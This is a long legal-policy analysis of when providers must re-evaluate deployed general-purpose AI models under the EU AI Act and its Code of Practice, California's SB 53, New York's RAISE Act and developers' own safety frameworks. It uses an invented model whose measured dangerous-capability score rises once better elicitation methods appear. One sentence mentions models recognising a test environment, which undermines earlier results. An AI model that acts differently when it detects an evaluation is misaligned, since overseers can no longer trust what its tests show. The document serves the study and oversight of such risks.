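A new result can lead to a duty to evaluate a model again or to a finding that the first evaluation was inadequate, but the duty does not imply the finding. When the better method gives the invented model a score of 55%, the provider has a reason to test again, but the result alone does not make the December test inadequate.

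The Commission would need evidence from December to find fault with the December test. For example, it might discover that the provider had left out tools it already used in its own products. The later score could prompt an inquiry and show how much the omission mattered. If the Commission found no such omission, the test would remain adequate, no matter how wrong its result turned out to be.

Failing to test again is a separate breach with its own dates. Suppose the provider learned of the new method in May 2027, could have finished a new evaluation by the end of June, and did nothing until the attack in November. Its fault would lie in the months before the attack. The Commission would have to show that the provider knew or should have known about the method, that the method was credible, and that a careful provider would have used it, but it would not have to show any fault in the original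 release.

It is also possible that nobody was at fault. The provider may have tested well in December and promptly started a new evaluation in May, only for an attacker to strike before the evaluation finished. The model would then be dangerous even though nobody had broken Article 55, and the Commission would need powers that do not depend on a breach.

### What the AI Office may test

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand a provider's documentation. Under Article 92, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may do so for either of two purposes, which call for different methods.

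One purpose of the AI Office's own tests is to check whether the provider has complied with the Act when the documents are insufficient. For this purpose, the AI Office should try to reconstruct what a good test would have found at the relevant time. The other purpose is to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts. This requires knowing what the model can do now, so the AI Office has good reason to use the newest methods. If it tested the invented model in June 2027 and found a score of 55%, it would have evidence of a present danger, whatever it thought of the December test.

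*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to ask for a model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. With the weights, the AI Office could fine-tune the model or build its own harness, and so use elicitation methods that outsiders cannot.

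Neither Article 92 nor the regulation requires providers to keep old versions of their models. If the provider of the invented model overwrites the January version in September 2027, an evaluation in 2030 can measure only the later version. The AI Office would then have to rely on written records to work out what the first test should have found.

After an evaluation, the Commission can act under Article 93 without proving that the provider did anything wrong. It may request mitigation measures if the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, and where necessary it may ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 93 also allows requests for measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55. To act on an outdated safety test under Article 93, the Commission would therefore have to rely on its concern about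 the risk or on its power to restrict the model.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission impose interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, but only if it first finds that the provider appears to have infringed the Act. Suppose a new method reveals a danger in a model that the provider tested properly. Under the continuous reading, the provider might appear to have infringed the Act as soon as the old test goes out of date. Under the test-date reading, the Commission would need to find another breach or use the slower route of Article 93.

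### Fines and time limits

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Under Article 99, which covers most other fines under the Act, intention and negligence are only factors to consider.

The requirement to show negligence limits how far a later method can count against a provider. The Commission has to ask what a careful provider would have done at the time, with the knowledge it had or should have had. It could not fine the provider of the invented model for failing in December to use a method that nobody had thought of, but it could fine the provider for ignoring the method in the summer of 2027 if it showed that a careful competitor would have responded. Even if the Court adopted the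 continuous reading, the negligence requirement would prevent a fine on the day a new paper appeared.

The fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, so the choice of reading also affects the fine. The infringement may have lasted since January 2027 if the original test was inadequate, but it began some weeks after the May 2027 paper if the provider's failure to retest was the infringement. When setting the fine, the Commission must also take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice, and it describes compliance with them in the guidelines as a possible mitigating factor.

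The implementing regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. The period starts on the day of the conduct or, if the conduct continues, on the day it stops. Each investigative step, such as a request for documents, restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If the provider's breach was releasing the invented model without an adequate evaluation, and this counts as a single act, the period ends in January 2032 unless an investigative step restarts it. If the breach was keeping the model available without retesting it, the period doesn't start until the provider retests or withdraws the model. A decision in 2030 would be in time either way.

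Under the regulation, the Commission can also reopen proceedings that it closed without a fine if the systemic risks of the model change significantly. A better elicitation method might lead it to do so. One could argue that such a method changes only what people know about the risk, but the risk itself may also have grown, since attackers can read the paper that describes the method.

### The effect of standards and codes

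A provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to have met the obligations that the standard covers. If a standard published in 2028 listed particular elicitation methods, a provider that used them in 2029 would benefit from the presumption even if researchers had since published better ones. In effect, the state of the art would be fixed until the standard was revised. If methods are superseded after about seven months, a two-year-old standard could be three methods behind.

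Standard-setters could avoid this by describing a process. For example, they could require providers to review the literature every quarter or to measure how much a score rises with extra effort. Such a standard would go out of date more slowly, but providers would be less certain whether a particular test was good enough.

Nothing in Article 55(2) makes a later standard binding on earlier tests. If the invented provider did not use a method in the 2028 standard, that alone does not show that it broke the law in 2026. The standard could still be evidence if it recorded practices that were already common in 2026. In the guidelines, the Commission reserves the right to consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards "if available", and no standard is available before it is published.

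Codes of practice have a weaker effect than harmonised standards because they create no presumption of conformity. The EU published its Code in July 2025, but the Code does not tie providers to the methods of that date, because what its definitions cover changes as the field develops. In its questions and answers on the Code, the European Commission says it expects the AI Office to review the text at least every two years. A provider that has signed the Code cannot use the publication date as its reference date, and the Code's measures determine when it must test again.

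A provider that has not signed the Code of Practice must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The Commission suggests that such providers compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Terms in the Code whose meaning changes over time, such as "state of the art", can therefore influence how the Commission treats providers that never agreed to them.

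### The 2026 amendments and the Court

The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, did not settle which date's methods count. It left Articles 55, 92, 101 and 111(3) unchanged and added another undated reference to the state of the art. Its Recital 12, on AI systems that generate intimate images without consent, treats safeguards as adequate if they align with "state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably work, but does not specify as of what date.

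The Omnibus removed the Commission's power under Article 56(6) to approve a code by a legal act that gave it general validity across the EU. The ground for removal was that codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. The 2025 guidelines still describe this power. A harmonised standard is now the instrument most likely to keep the state of the art fixed for every provider. If the standards bodies fail to deliver one, the Commission may adopt common specifications under Article 41.

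The Omnibus also clarified the exemption for older high-risk systems in Article 111(2). The exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market, and later units share it as long as the design stays the same. This release-date rule, which has an exception for significant changes, shows that the legislators can set a precise date when they want to. But it concerns which law applies to a system, so it gives little guidance on which methods count for an evaluation.

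If a dispute over Article 55 reaches the Court of Justice, the Court will decide what the article means. The most direct route is to challenge a fine, because Article 101 gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction to cancel, reduce or increase it. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A provider accused of using outdated methods could argue in its reply that the Commission has chosen the wrong date, and repeat the argument in court. The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since 2 August 2026, so until a case reaches the Court, providers have the text of the Act and the Commission's interpretation, which does not bind the Court.

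## When the EU Code of Practice requires a deployed model to be evaluated again

The AI Act obliges providers to assess risks continuously but does not specify when they must test a released model again. The Code of Practice gives companies that have signed it a more definite procedure. Its Safety and Security chapter combines frequent, lighter tests with occasional full assessments. The chapter also covers the hypothetical case from May 2027, in which the model is unchanged but researchers have found a better way to test it.

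### Lighter tests and full assessments

Under Measure 1.2 of the chapter, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout the model lifecycle. Each signatory chooses the trigger points for these evaluations and justifies them in its Safety and Security Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. Samwald and colleagues suggest defining the trigger points by time, computing power, stage of development, or changes in who can use the model and which tools it has.

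A developer that adopted METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), would test a model each time its effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or opening it to more teams. METR applies these triggers only during development, so a signatory would have to add others for the years after release.

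The lighter tests do not have to meet Appendix 3, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation, so a provider may repeat an old test. Repeating a test helps the provider notice changes in a model, since the results are easy to compare, but not that the test has become too weak. If the provider of the invented model reran its December 2026 test every month, it would get about 30% every time until it added the new tools, and it would see no reason in those results to look more closely.

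In a full assessment, the signatory identifies the risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. Appendix 3 applies to the model evaluations in the risk analysis. The signatory must also bring in independent external evaluators, unless it has searched early and found no qualified ones, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

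Every model needs a full assessment before release. Afterwards, the results of lighter tests, monitoring or incident reports may lead the signatory to look more closely or to repeat the full assessment. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) likewise treats more extensive evaluations as dependent on the results of lighter ones. But Measure 1.2 also requires a new full assessment under the conditions in Measure 7.6, which covers updates to the Model Report.

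### The trigger for improved methods

The Model Report is the document in which a signatory tells the AI Office how it assessed a model and why the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, the signatory must update it when there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" this justification. The measure gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions that the signatory had named in the report as ending the justification has come about.
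2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will do so. More computing power for each answer can have this effect.
3. People use the model differently, or companies have built it into other systems.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. Developments have cast doubt on the evaluations themselves.

The fifth example includes developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods". It also includes those that undermine the external validity of past evaluations, meaning how well their results predict behaviour outside the test. For instance, if researchers discovered that models could recognise a popular test environment, earlier results from it would lose external validity even if nobody had a better test.

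Under the Code, an improved evaluation method leads to a new test. The method gives the signatory reasonable grounds to doubt its justification, which meets the condition in Measure 7.6. Measure 1.2 then requires a full assessment, and Measure 3.2 requires the evaluations in that assessment to be "at least state-of-the-art". The signatory conducts these evaluations after the improved method has appeared, so the natural reading is that they must use the methods of that later date. It would make little sense to reopen an assessment because methods had improved and then repeat it with the old ones. The Code therefore fits the test-date reading of Article 55.

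It is less clear whether every material improvement in methods triggers a new assessment of every model. The fifth example is only an example of grounds for doubting the justification for a particular model. It ends with developments that "for other reasons" suggest the assessment is materially inaccurate, which implies that better methods count because they too suggest inaccuracy. A better test of biological knowledge, for instance, gives no reason to doubt a finding about cyber-attacks. A strict reader could still point out that the example makes no exception for obviously harmless models.

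A signatory can often find out which models are affected by first trying the new method in a lighter test. If a model's score rises from 2% to 3%, its justification probably still holds, but if the score rises from 30% to 50%, the signatory needs a full assessment. A hasty trial may miss most of the gain, so a small rise is reassuring only if the testers applied the method properly.

METR's template reproduces most of Measure 7.6 but leaves out the words about improved methods. It does include the undermining of external validity and material changes in "any of the inputs" to the decision that a risk is acceptable, and a better method could come under either. METR notes that the template may not fully comply with the Code. Measure 7.6 would still bind a signatory that copied the template, but the signatory's staff might not know to look out for new methods.

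A new full assessment also involves more than rerunning the provider's own tests. METR concludes in a footnote that most circumstances that require a Model Report update also require new external evaluations, because Appendix 3 makes them part of the full process.

### Deadlines

The Code's deadlines depend on what prompts the new work.

| Event | What the signatory must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
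| Release of a model | Full assessment and Model Report | By release |
| Deliberate change that calls for an update | Full assessment and updated report | Before the change reaches the market |
| Better evaluation method, or another ground the signatory did not cause | Full assessment and updated report | A "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware |
| Six months pass, for the signatory's most capable models | Full assessment and updated report | At least every six months |
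| Twelve months pass after release | Assessment of the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds |
| Serious incident | Initial incident report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

A signatory has five business days after confirming an updated report to give the AI Office access to it. A signatory about to release a model may send the report up to 15 business days late, provided the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and receives an interim version immediately. The interim version must already explain why the risks are acceptable, so the extension does not delay the assessment itself.

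The Code does not define a "reasonable amount of time". Samwald and colleagues mention an open call of 20 business days as a way to find external evaluators, and their minimum for most evaluations is also 20 business days. A signatory that held the call and then ran the evaluation would need about two months, plus time to understand the new method and write the report. A company with evaluators already under contract could finish sooner. Six months would be hard to justify for a model close to a danger threshold, especially as the Code normally expects a routine update on the most capable models within six months.

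A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the signatory has identified. The six-month rule also stops applying when a model is no longer among the signatory's most capable.

An unchanged model can therefore go for years without a scheduled update. The first exemption still applies when elicitation methods improve, because elicitation, as the Code defines it, only reveals capabilities the model already had and does not change them. None of the three exemptions applies to the first paragraph of Measure 7.6, which contains the trigger for improved methods. That trigger may be the only provision in the Code that requires testing an unchanged model with newer methods.

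Outsiders may also find it hard to confirm that a model is unchanged. *Silent Updates* (2026) is about this gap in what companies disclose after release.

In the yearly Framework assessment, the signatory checks whether its procedures suit the risks of its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months, and whether it has followed those procedures. It must then update the Framework without undue delay so that it is "at least state-of-the-art". A Framework that still prescribed an outdated harness should fail this assessment. However, the Code does not require the signatory to retest each model as part of the yearly assessment, and its examples of reasons for an earlier assessment do not include improved evaluation methods.

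### What a signatory need not repeat

A full assessment can reuse earlier work. Under recital (c) of the chapter, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate to the systemic risks", and Measure 1.2 applies the same principle to parts of an assessment. If a new elicitation method for cyber-attacks appears, for example, a signatory could keep its analysis of who might attack and how, and its results on biological weapons. It would have to redo the cyber tests and anything that relied on their scores.

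This allowance is wider than it first appears, because the glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, "whether through best practices, the state of the art" or something more innovative. A signatory might argue that an old evaluation remains appropriate as long as it still meets best practice, even though the state of the art has advanced. This argument fails for the invented model, because a test that misses 25 points of ability no longer serves its purpose. The argument is much stronger for a model far below the threshold, and it is consistent with the allowance for less advanced methods in recital (a).

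A broader exemption covers models that are no more dangerous than an earlier one. Appendix 2 lets a signatory use an existing model as a "safe reference model" for a particular risk. A new model counts as similarly safe or safer if it raises no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher on relevant state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. Such a model does not need external evaluators before release or during monitoring. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this "a pretty broad ranging clause".

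A model can qualify as a reference model if it has passed a full assessment under the Code or was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. The second route does not require any evaluation by the Code's methods. For example, OpenAI's o3 was on the market before that date, so OpenAI could in principle use it as the reference for a small model released in 2027, as long as the company had no other reasonable grounds to believe that o3's risks were unacceptable.

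That last condition applies to every reference model and makes later methods count again. If a better method reveals that the reference model is dangerous, that model can no longer serve as a reference, and the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. During those six months, the newer model may stay on the market with a reduced assessment that rests on a discredited comparison. The general duty to act on reasonable grounds still applies, so the signatory could not ignore clear evidence of danger just because the six months had not run out.

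The comparison can also mislead because two models may score the same on a lightweight benchmark and still respond very differently to better elicitation. The Code calls for signatories to leave a safety margin wide enough for measurement errors, but it does not require them to repeat the comparison each time the benchmarks improve.

### How large an improvement has to be

The trigger applies only when methods improve "materially", a word that the glossary does not define. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows how one might interpret such terms. It analyses the commitment on who within a company is responsible for risk, considering the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rule. It also applies proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should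 be read so that it has practical effect.

A workable reading of "materially" would include any new method that could change the assessment of a model's systemic risk. In ordinary legal usage, something is material if it could affect a decision. Elsewhere in the chapter, Appendix 2 lets signatories disregard minor increases in capability that cause no material increase in risk, so the word refers to consequences more than to technical novelty. Recital (i) calls for an interpretation that serves the assessment and reduction of systemic risks. If a method counted only once someone had proved that it made this particular model look dangerous, the trigger would have little effect, because the new assessment is meant to find that out.

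The safety margin offers a way to put a number on this. Suppose a model scored s, the danger threshold is T, and the signatory allowed a margin of m for abilities that its testers had failed to draw out. Its justification then depends on

s + m < T.

If a new method adds g points to the scores of comparable models and g is greater than m, the signatory's assumption about hidden ability was wrong. The method should count as material even if s + g is still below T, because the signatory no longer has the margin it relied on. The provider of the invented model could not have used a margin of more than 20 points and still released the model, so a method that adds 25 points to the scores of comparable models would be material whatever margin the provider chose.

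This test is only an interpretation, and it needs comparable models on which somebody has already tried the method. A signatory can make its position clearer in advance in the Model Report, which Measure 7.2 requires to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It could write that it will reassess the model if a published method raises the scores of similar models by more than its margin. If that happens, the first example in Measure 7.6 applies, and there is no need to settle what "materially" means.

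The Code's definition of the state of the art doesn't mention time, unlike its definition of best practice. The term still cannot mean the methods of July 2025, when the Code was published, because Measure 7.6 expressly refers to developments that improve the state of the art. But the definition leaves open which methods have reached the state of the art on a particular day. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), published nine months after the Code, is devoted to this problem. Measure 10.1 helps a little, since signatories that rely on a particular best-practice or state-of-the-art method must keep track of why they chose it. These records should at least show which method a company believed was best when it ran the test.

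A better method may also appear between the end of testing and the day of release. If one appears on 10 January 2027, shortly before the invented model goes on the market, the provider could argue that it has a reasonable time to respond and may release the model in the meantime. That would give it a grace period, which a strict release-day rule does not. But under Measure 4.2, a signatory that can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable must take appropriate measures before proceeding. If the gains published for the new method are larger than the provider's safety margin, the provider should wait or restrict access until it has tried the method.

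### A deadline that starts with awareness

The time for responding to a better method starts only when the signatory "becomes aware of the grounds" for an update. On its own, this rule gives companies an incentive not to look for new methods. A company that never looks might never have a deadline, while one that looks and tests its model promptly may find a score of 55% and have to restrict or withdraw a product that earns money.

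The provision usually cited is Measure 3.1, which requires signatories to gather model-independent information about each risk. Suggested methods include literature reviews, web searches, expert interviews and forecasts. A provider that did a serious literature review would be very unlikely to miss a method that nearly doubled the scores of comparable models.

But Measure 3.1 is part of the analysis step of the full assessment, and Measure 1.2 does not list it among the tasks that signatories perform continuously. A provider could review the literature thoroughly before release, stop until something triggered another full assessment, and so miss a new paper that should have triggered one.

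Post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5 provides a better answer, because it is continuous and one of its stated purposes is to show whether the Model Report needs updating. Better evaluation methods are a ground for an update, so monitoring that never looks for them does not serve that purpose. The measure's examples include public leaderboards, community-driven evaluations and support for outside research on the model, all of which are likely places for a new method to appear. A company that deliberately avoids these sources breaches the monitoring duty, even if it never became aware of the method.

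External evaluators make it harder for a provider to remain unaware of what its model can do. For monitoring, signatories must give an adequate number of these evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can then try a new elicitation method without waiting for the provider. The provider may not retaliate against evaluators who keep to certain conditions, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings.

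This protection is limited because the provider writes the criteria for selecting evaluators, the Code does not define how many evaluators are adequate, and evaluators have no duty to try each new method. Models that count as similarly safe or safer are exempt from the access rule. The protection also depends on the quality of the evaluators. The AI Office has held a workshop on evaluator quality, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

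A signatory also gains little by reading a paper and declining to draw conclusions from it. The duty to update applies when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that its justification has been undermined, and that test is objective. Once the signatory knows about the method and the size of the reported gains, it probably has those grounds, whatever its staff believe. A researcher or the AI Office could make sure it knows by sending it the paper.

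The awareness rule also puts providers with strong research teams at a disadvantage. A provider that privately develops a better elicitation method learns before anyone else that its old tests were weak, so its deadline starts first. Competitors that do less research can wait until somebody publishes the method. Recital (f) encourages signatories to advance the state of the art, and recital (e) mentions the advantages of sharing evaluation methods. Sharing would reduce this disadvantage, because competitors would then have to respond to the method too.

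On paper, companies have less incentive to avoid looking for new methods than Measure 7.6 alone suggests. In practice, the strength of that incentive depends on whether the AI Office checks how signatories monitor research. The Office could easily ask each company when it first discussed a well-known method, and a late date or no answer would suggest weak monitoring.

### The invented model under the Code

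The provider of the invented model begins lighter tests in March 2026, during training. It must confirm its Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. In December 2026 it carries out a full assessment with external evaluators, and it gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model is released in January 2027. The 30% score is state of the art at that time, but the provider must still justify its safety margin.

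When researchers publish the better method in May 2027, the trigger for improved methods applies. If the provider notices the paper that month, it could find external evaluators and finish a new assessment in July, about four months before the attack. The result would be 55%, above the danger threshold. Under Measure 4.2, the provider would then have to either add safeguards and assess the model again, restrict access, or take the model off the market.

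Although July is also six months after release, the provider does not owe a scheduled update, because the model hasn't changed since January. If the provider overlooked the May paper, the six-month rule would not require it to correct the mistake.

Adding the new tools in September 2027 is a deliberate change, so the provider must complete a full assessment before users get them. The assessment must use the methods current in September, which give at least 55% even without the tools. To follow the Code, the provider would have to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the tools and also act on the version already on sale. If it only reran the December 2026 test with the tools added, it would breach the Code regardless of when it had heard about the May paper.

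Whether the provider was complying with the Code in November therefore depends on what it did in the previous six months. If it had added safeguards that met the Code's standards and the attacker defeated them, it may have complied throughout. If it ignored the May paper and tested the tools with an outdated method, it breached the Code at least twice before the attack. The case is harder if the provider never added the tools and learned of the method only in October. Its reasonable time might not have run out by November, in which case the AI Office would have to argue that the provider's monitoring failed between May and October.

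After the attack, the provider must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The incident is a further ground for a full assessment and is likely to bring forward the Framework assessment otherwise due in January 2028. Under recital (j), reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

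### Revisions and practice so far

The Code has not changed since July 2025, and the European Commission still presents the original version on its website. If the AI Office reviews it at least every two years, as the Commission expects, the first review is due by July 2027. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will invite signatories to sign any updated text, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A revision that defined "materially" or set a fixed deadline for responding to new methods would therefore need the companies' agreement.

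The experts who led the drafting also wanted a faster mechanism. In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they recommended regular reviews, in very rare cases emergency updates that could take effect immediately, and continuing AI Office guidance on how to comply as new developments arise. Guidance is the easiest of these, because signatories already agreed in recital (i) that the chapter should be interpreted in accordance with the AI Office's guidance on the Act. The AI Office could use guidance to name particular elicitation methods as material improvements soon after they appear.

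The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office and the signatories discuss how to apply the Code, has covered related topics. In July 2026 the AI Office explained to it how data on the use of released models can complement pre-release evaluations, according to *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. CADE records no discussion of Model Report updates at that meeting. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes an earlier meeting that dealt with forecasts of when models will reach higher levels of capability. Such forecasts could also help signatories choose a margin for later improvements in testing.

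As of early December 2026, no known public report describes a signatory re-evaluating a released model under the Code because of a new method. This is only weak evidence that signatories are ignoring the trigger, because they send their full Model Reports to the AI Office and must publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The Commission also gained the power to fine providers only in August 2026.

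The ARC-AGI-3 results of July 2026 would have been a reasonable occasion for such a re-evaluation. The results came from puzzles, but a signatory whose cyber tests also discarded the model's earlier reasoning had good reason to run at least a lighter test with a better harness. If that test led to an updated Model Report, the required changelog would give the AI Office the reason for the update and its date.

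## How California, New York and developers' own frameworks set the date

California and New York each require large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Neither state requires developers to test with state-of-the-art methods, so the standard for an evaluation comes mostly from the version of the developer's framework in force at the time. Regulators can look up that version, although the developer can amend the framework.

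### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects.

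The developer must describe, among other subjects, how it approaches incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The clause gives no date. It also requires little, since a developer that explained why it had adopted only a few of these practices would still have described its approach. Because best practices must have industry consensus, a new method would not count for a while. On the German scale, this test belongs near the lowest step, the generally accepted rules of technology. The better method of May 2027 would probably not count until most large developers had adopted it.

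The developer must also describe when it will update the framework and how it decides that it has modified a model substantially enough to require a new public report, so developers in California set their own triggers for re-evaluation.

The statute does set some deadlines. A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. By the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

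None of these duties requires a developer to retest an unchanged model that is already on sale. The yearly review resembles the one in the EU Code, except that the resulting framework does not have to be state of the art.

The legislature found in *California SB 53* (2025) that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but section 22757.12 does not make such care a duty. A weak evaluation breaches the section only if the developer had promised a better one or misdescribed what it did. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must publish a framework.

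### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that Hochul had objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments brought the act close to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

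*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* repeats California's rules on the yearly review, the 30-day deadline and the transparency report almost word for word. One difference is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. New York therefore has a better argument against a framework that merely promises to test models when appropriate.

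The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, down from the original limits of $10 million and $30 million. Violations include cases where a developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Private parties cannot sue under the Act.

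A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask developers when they last tested each model on sale and which methods they used. From January 2028 it will publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to the Act.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would go beyond disclosure by making the office set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028. The office would review the standards every year and, where necessary, update them for changes in scientific understanding. The reference date would then depend partly on which version of the state's regulations was in force, and a developer could not lower that part of the standard on its own.

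### Federal law and pre-emption

As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides either law. An executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order does not itself suspend any state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

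Members of Congress have drafted at least two bills that would override state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that their bill would also require audits of the leading developers twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft would override state laws too, impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

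Either bill would change the reference date. Twice-yearly audits would add an outside check never more than about six months old, though its value would depend on the auditors' methods. A duty of care would raise the familiar negligence-law question of what a careful developer would have known. Anthropic argues that Congress should pre-empt state law only if it enacts a regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in the company's own proposal. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the November midterms but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

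### What developers promise about retesting

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, and the states enforce the one with the less detailed history. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to set out such a plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). In its announcement, Anthropic describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California and the EU on 28 May and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law.

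| Document | Time | Computing power or capability | New elicitation methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 (September 2023) | Every 3 months | Every fourfold increase in effective compute | Quarterly tests to catch better tools and fine-tuning |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 (October 2024) | Every 6 months of accumulated post-training improvements | Every fourfold increase in effective compute | Informal estimate of how future research will affect scores |
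| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | Separate analysis of a significantly more capable or riskier model | No separate trigger |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | No fixed interval | New frontier models, significant new features, unexpected jumps in capability | Reassessment "as needed" |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Decision every 6 months on updating the report, for models under the EU Act | Updated models or a suspected change in risk | No separate trigger |

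Anthropic's original three-month interval between evaluations lasted about a year. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late and then doubled the interval to six months, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). It explained that the extra days had let testers improve their elicitation, and that the three-month interval pushed teams to favour frequent tests over better ones. The same review found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers, so the concern about quality was real. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, objected that the new policy was weaker than the original and should at least have committed the company to a comprehensive assessment every six months.

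If a better method appears at a random point between two tests, the average wait for the next test is half the interval. Doubling the interval from three months to six therefore raises the average wait from six weeks to three months. Methods last perhaps seven months, so with six-monthly tests a new method could go unused for much of its useful life.

Anthropic also stopped prescribing particular methods. Version 1.0 had required it to use 1% of compute for elicitation. Version 2.0 instead required it to match the effort that adversaries were likely to make, much like the minimum in the EU Code. This standard is vaguer but less likely to go out of date than a specific method. If a framework names a harness, the reference date is in effect the day the developer wrote that requirement.

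The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer than the statutes to naming a reference date. Each Risk Report describes the company's models and actions as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every publicly available model, including old ones, and must present the evaluations and other evidence behind the assessment. The coverage date determines which models and safeguards the report describes, but the policy does not explicitly require Anthropic to rerun an old model's evaluations with the methods of that date.

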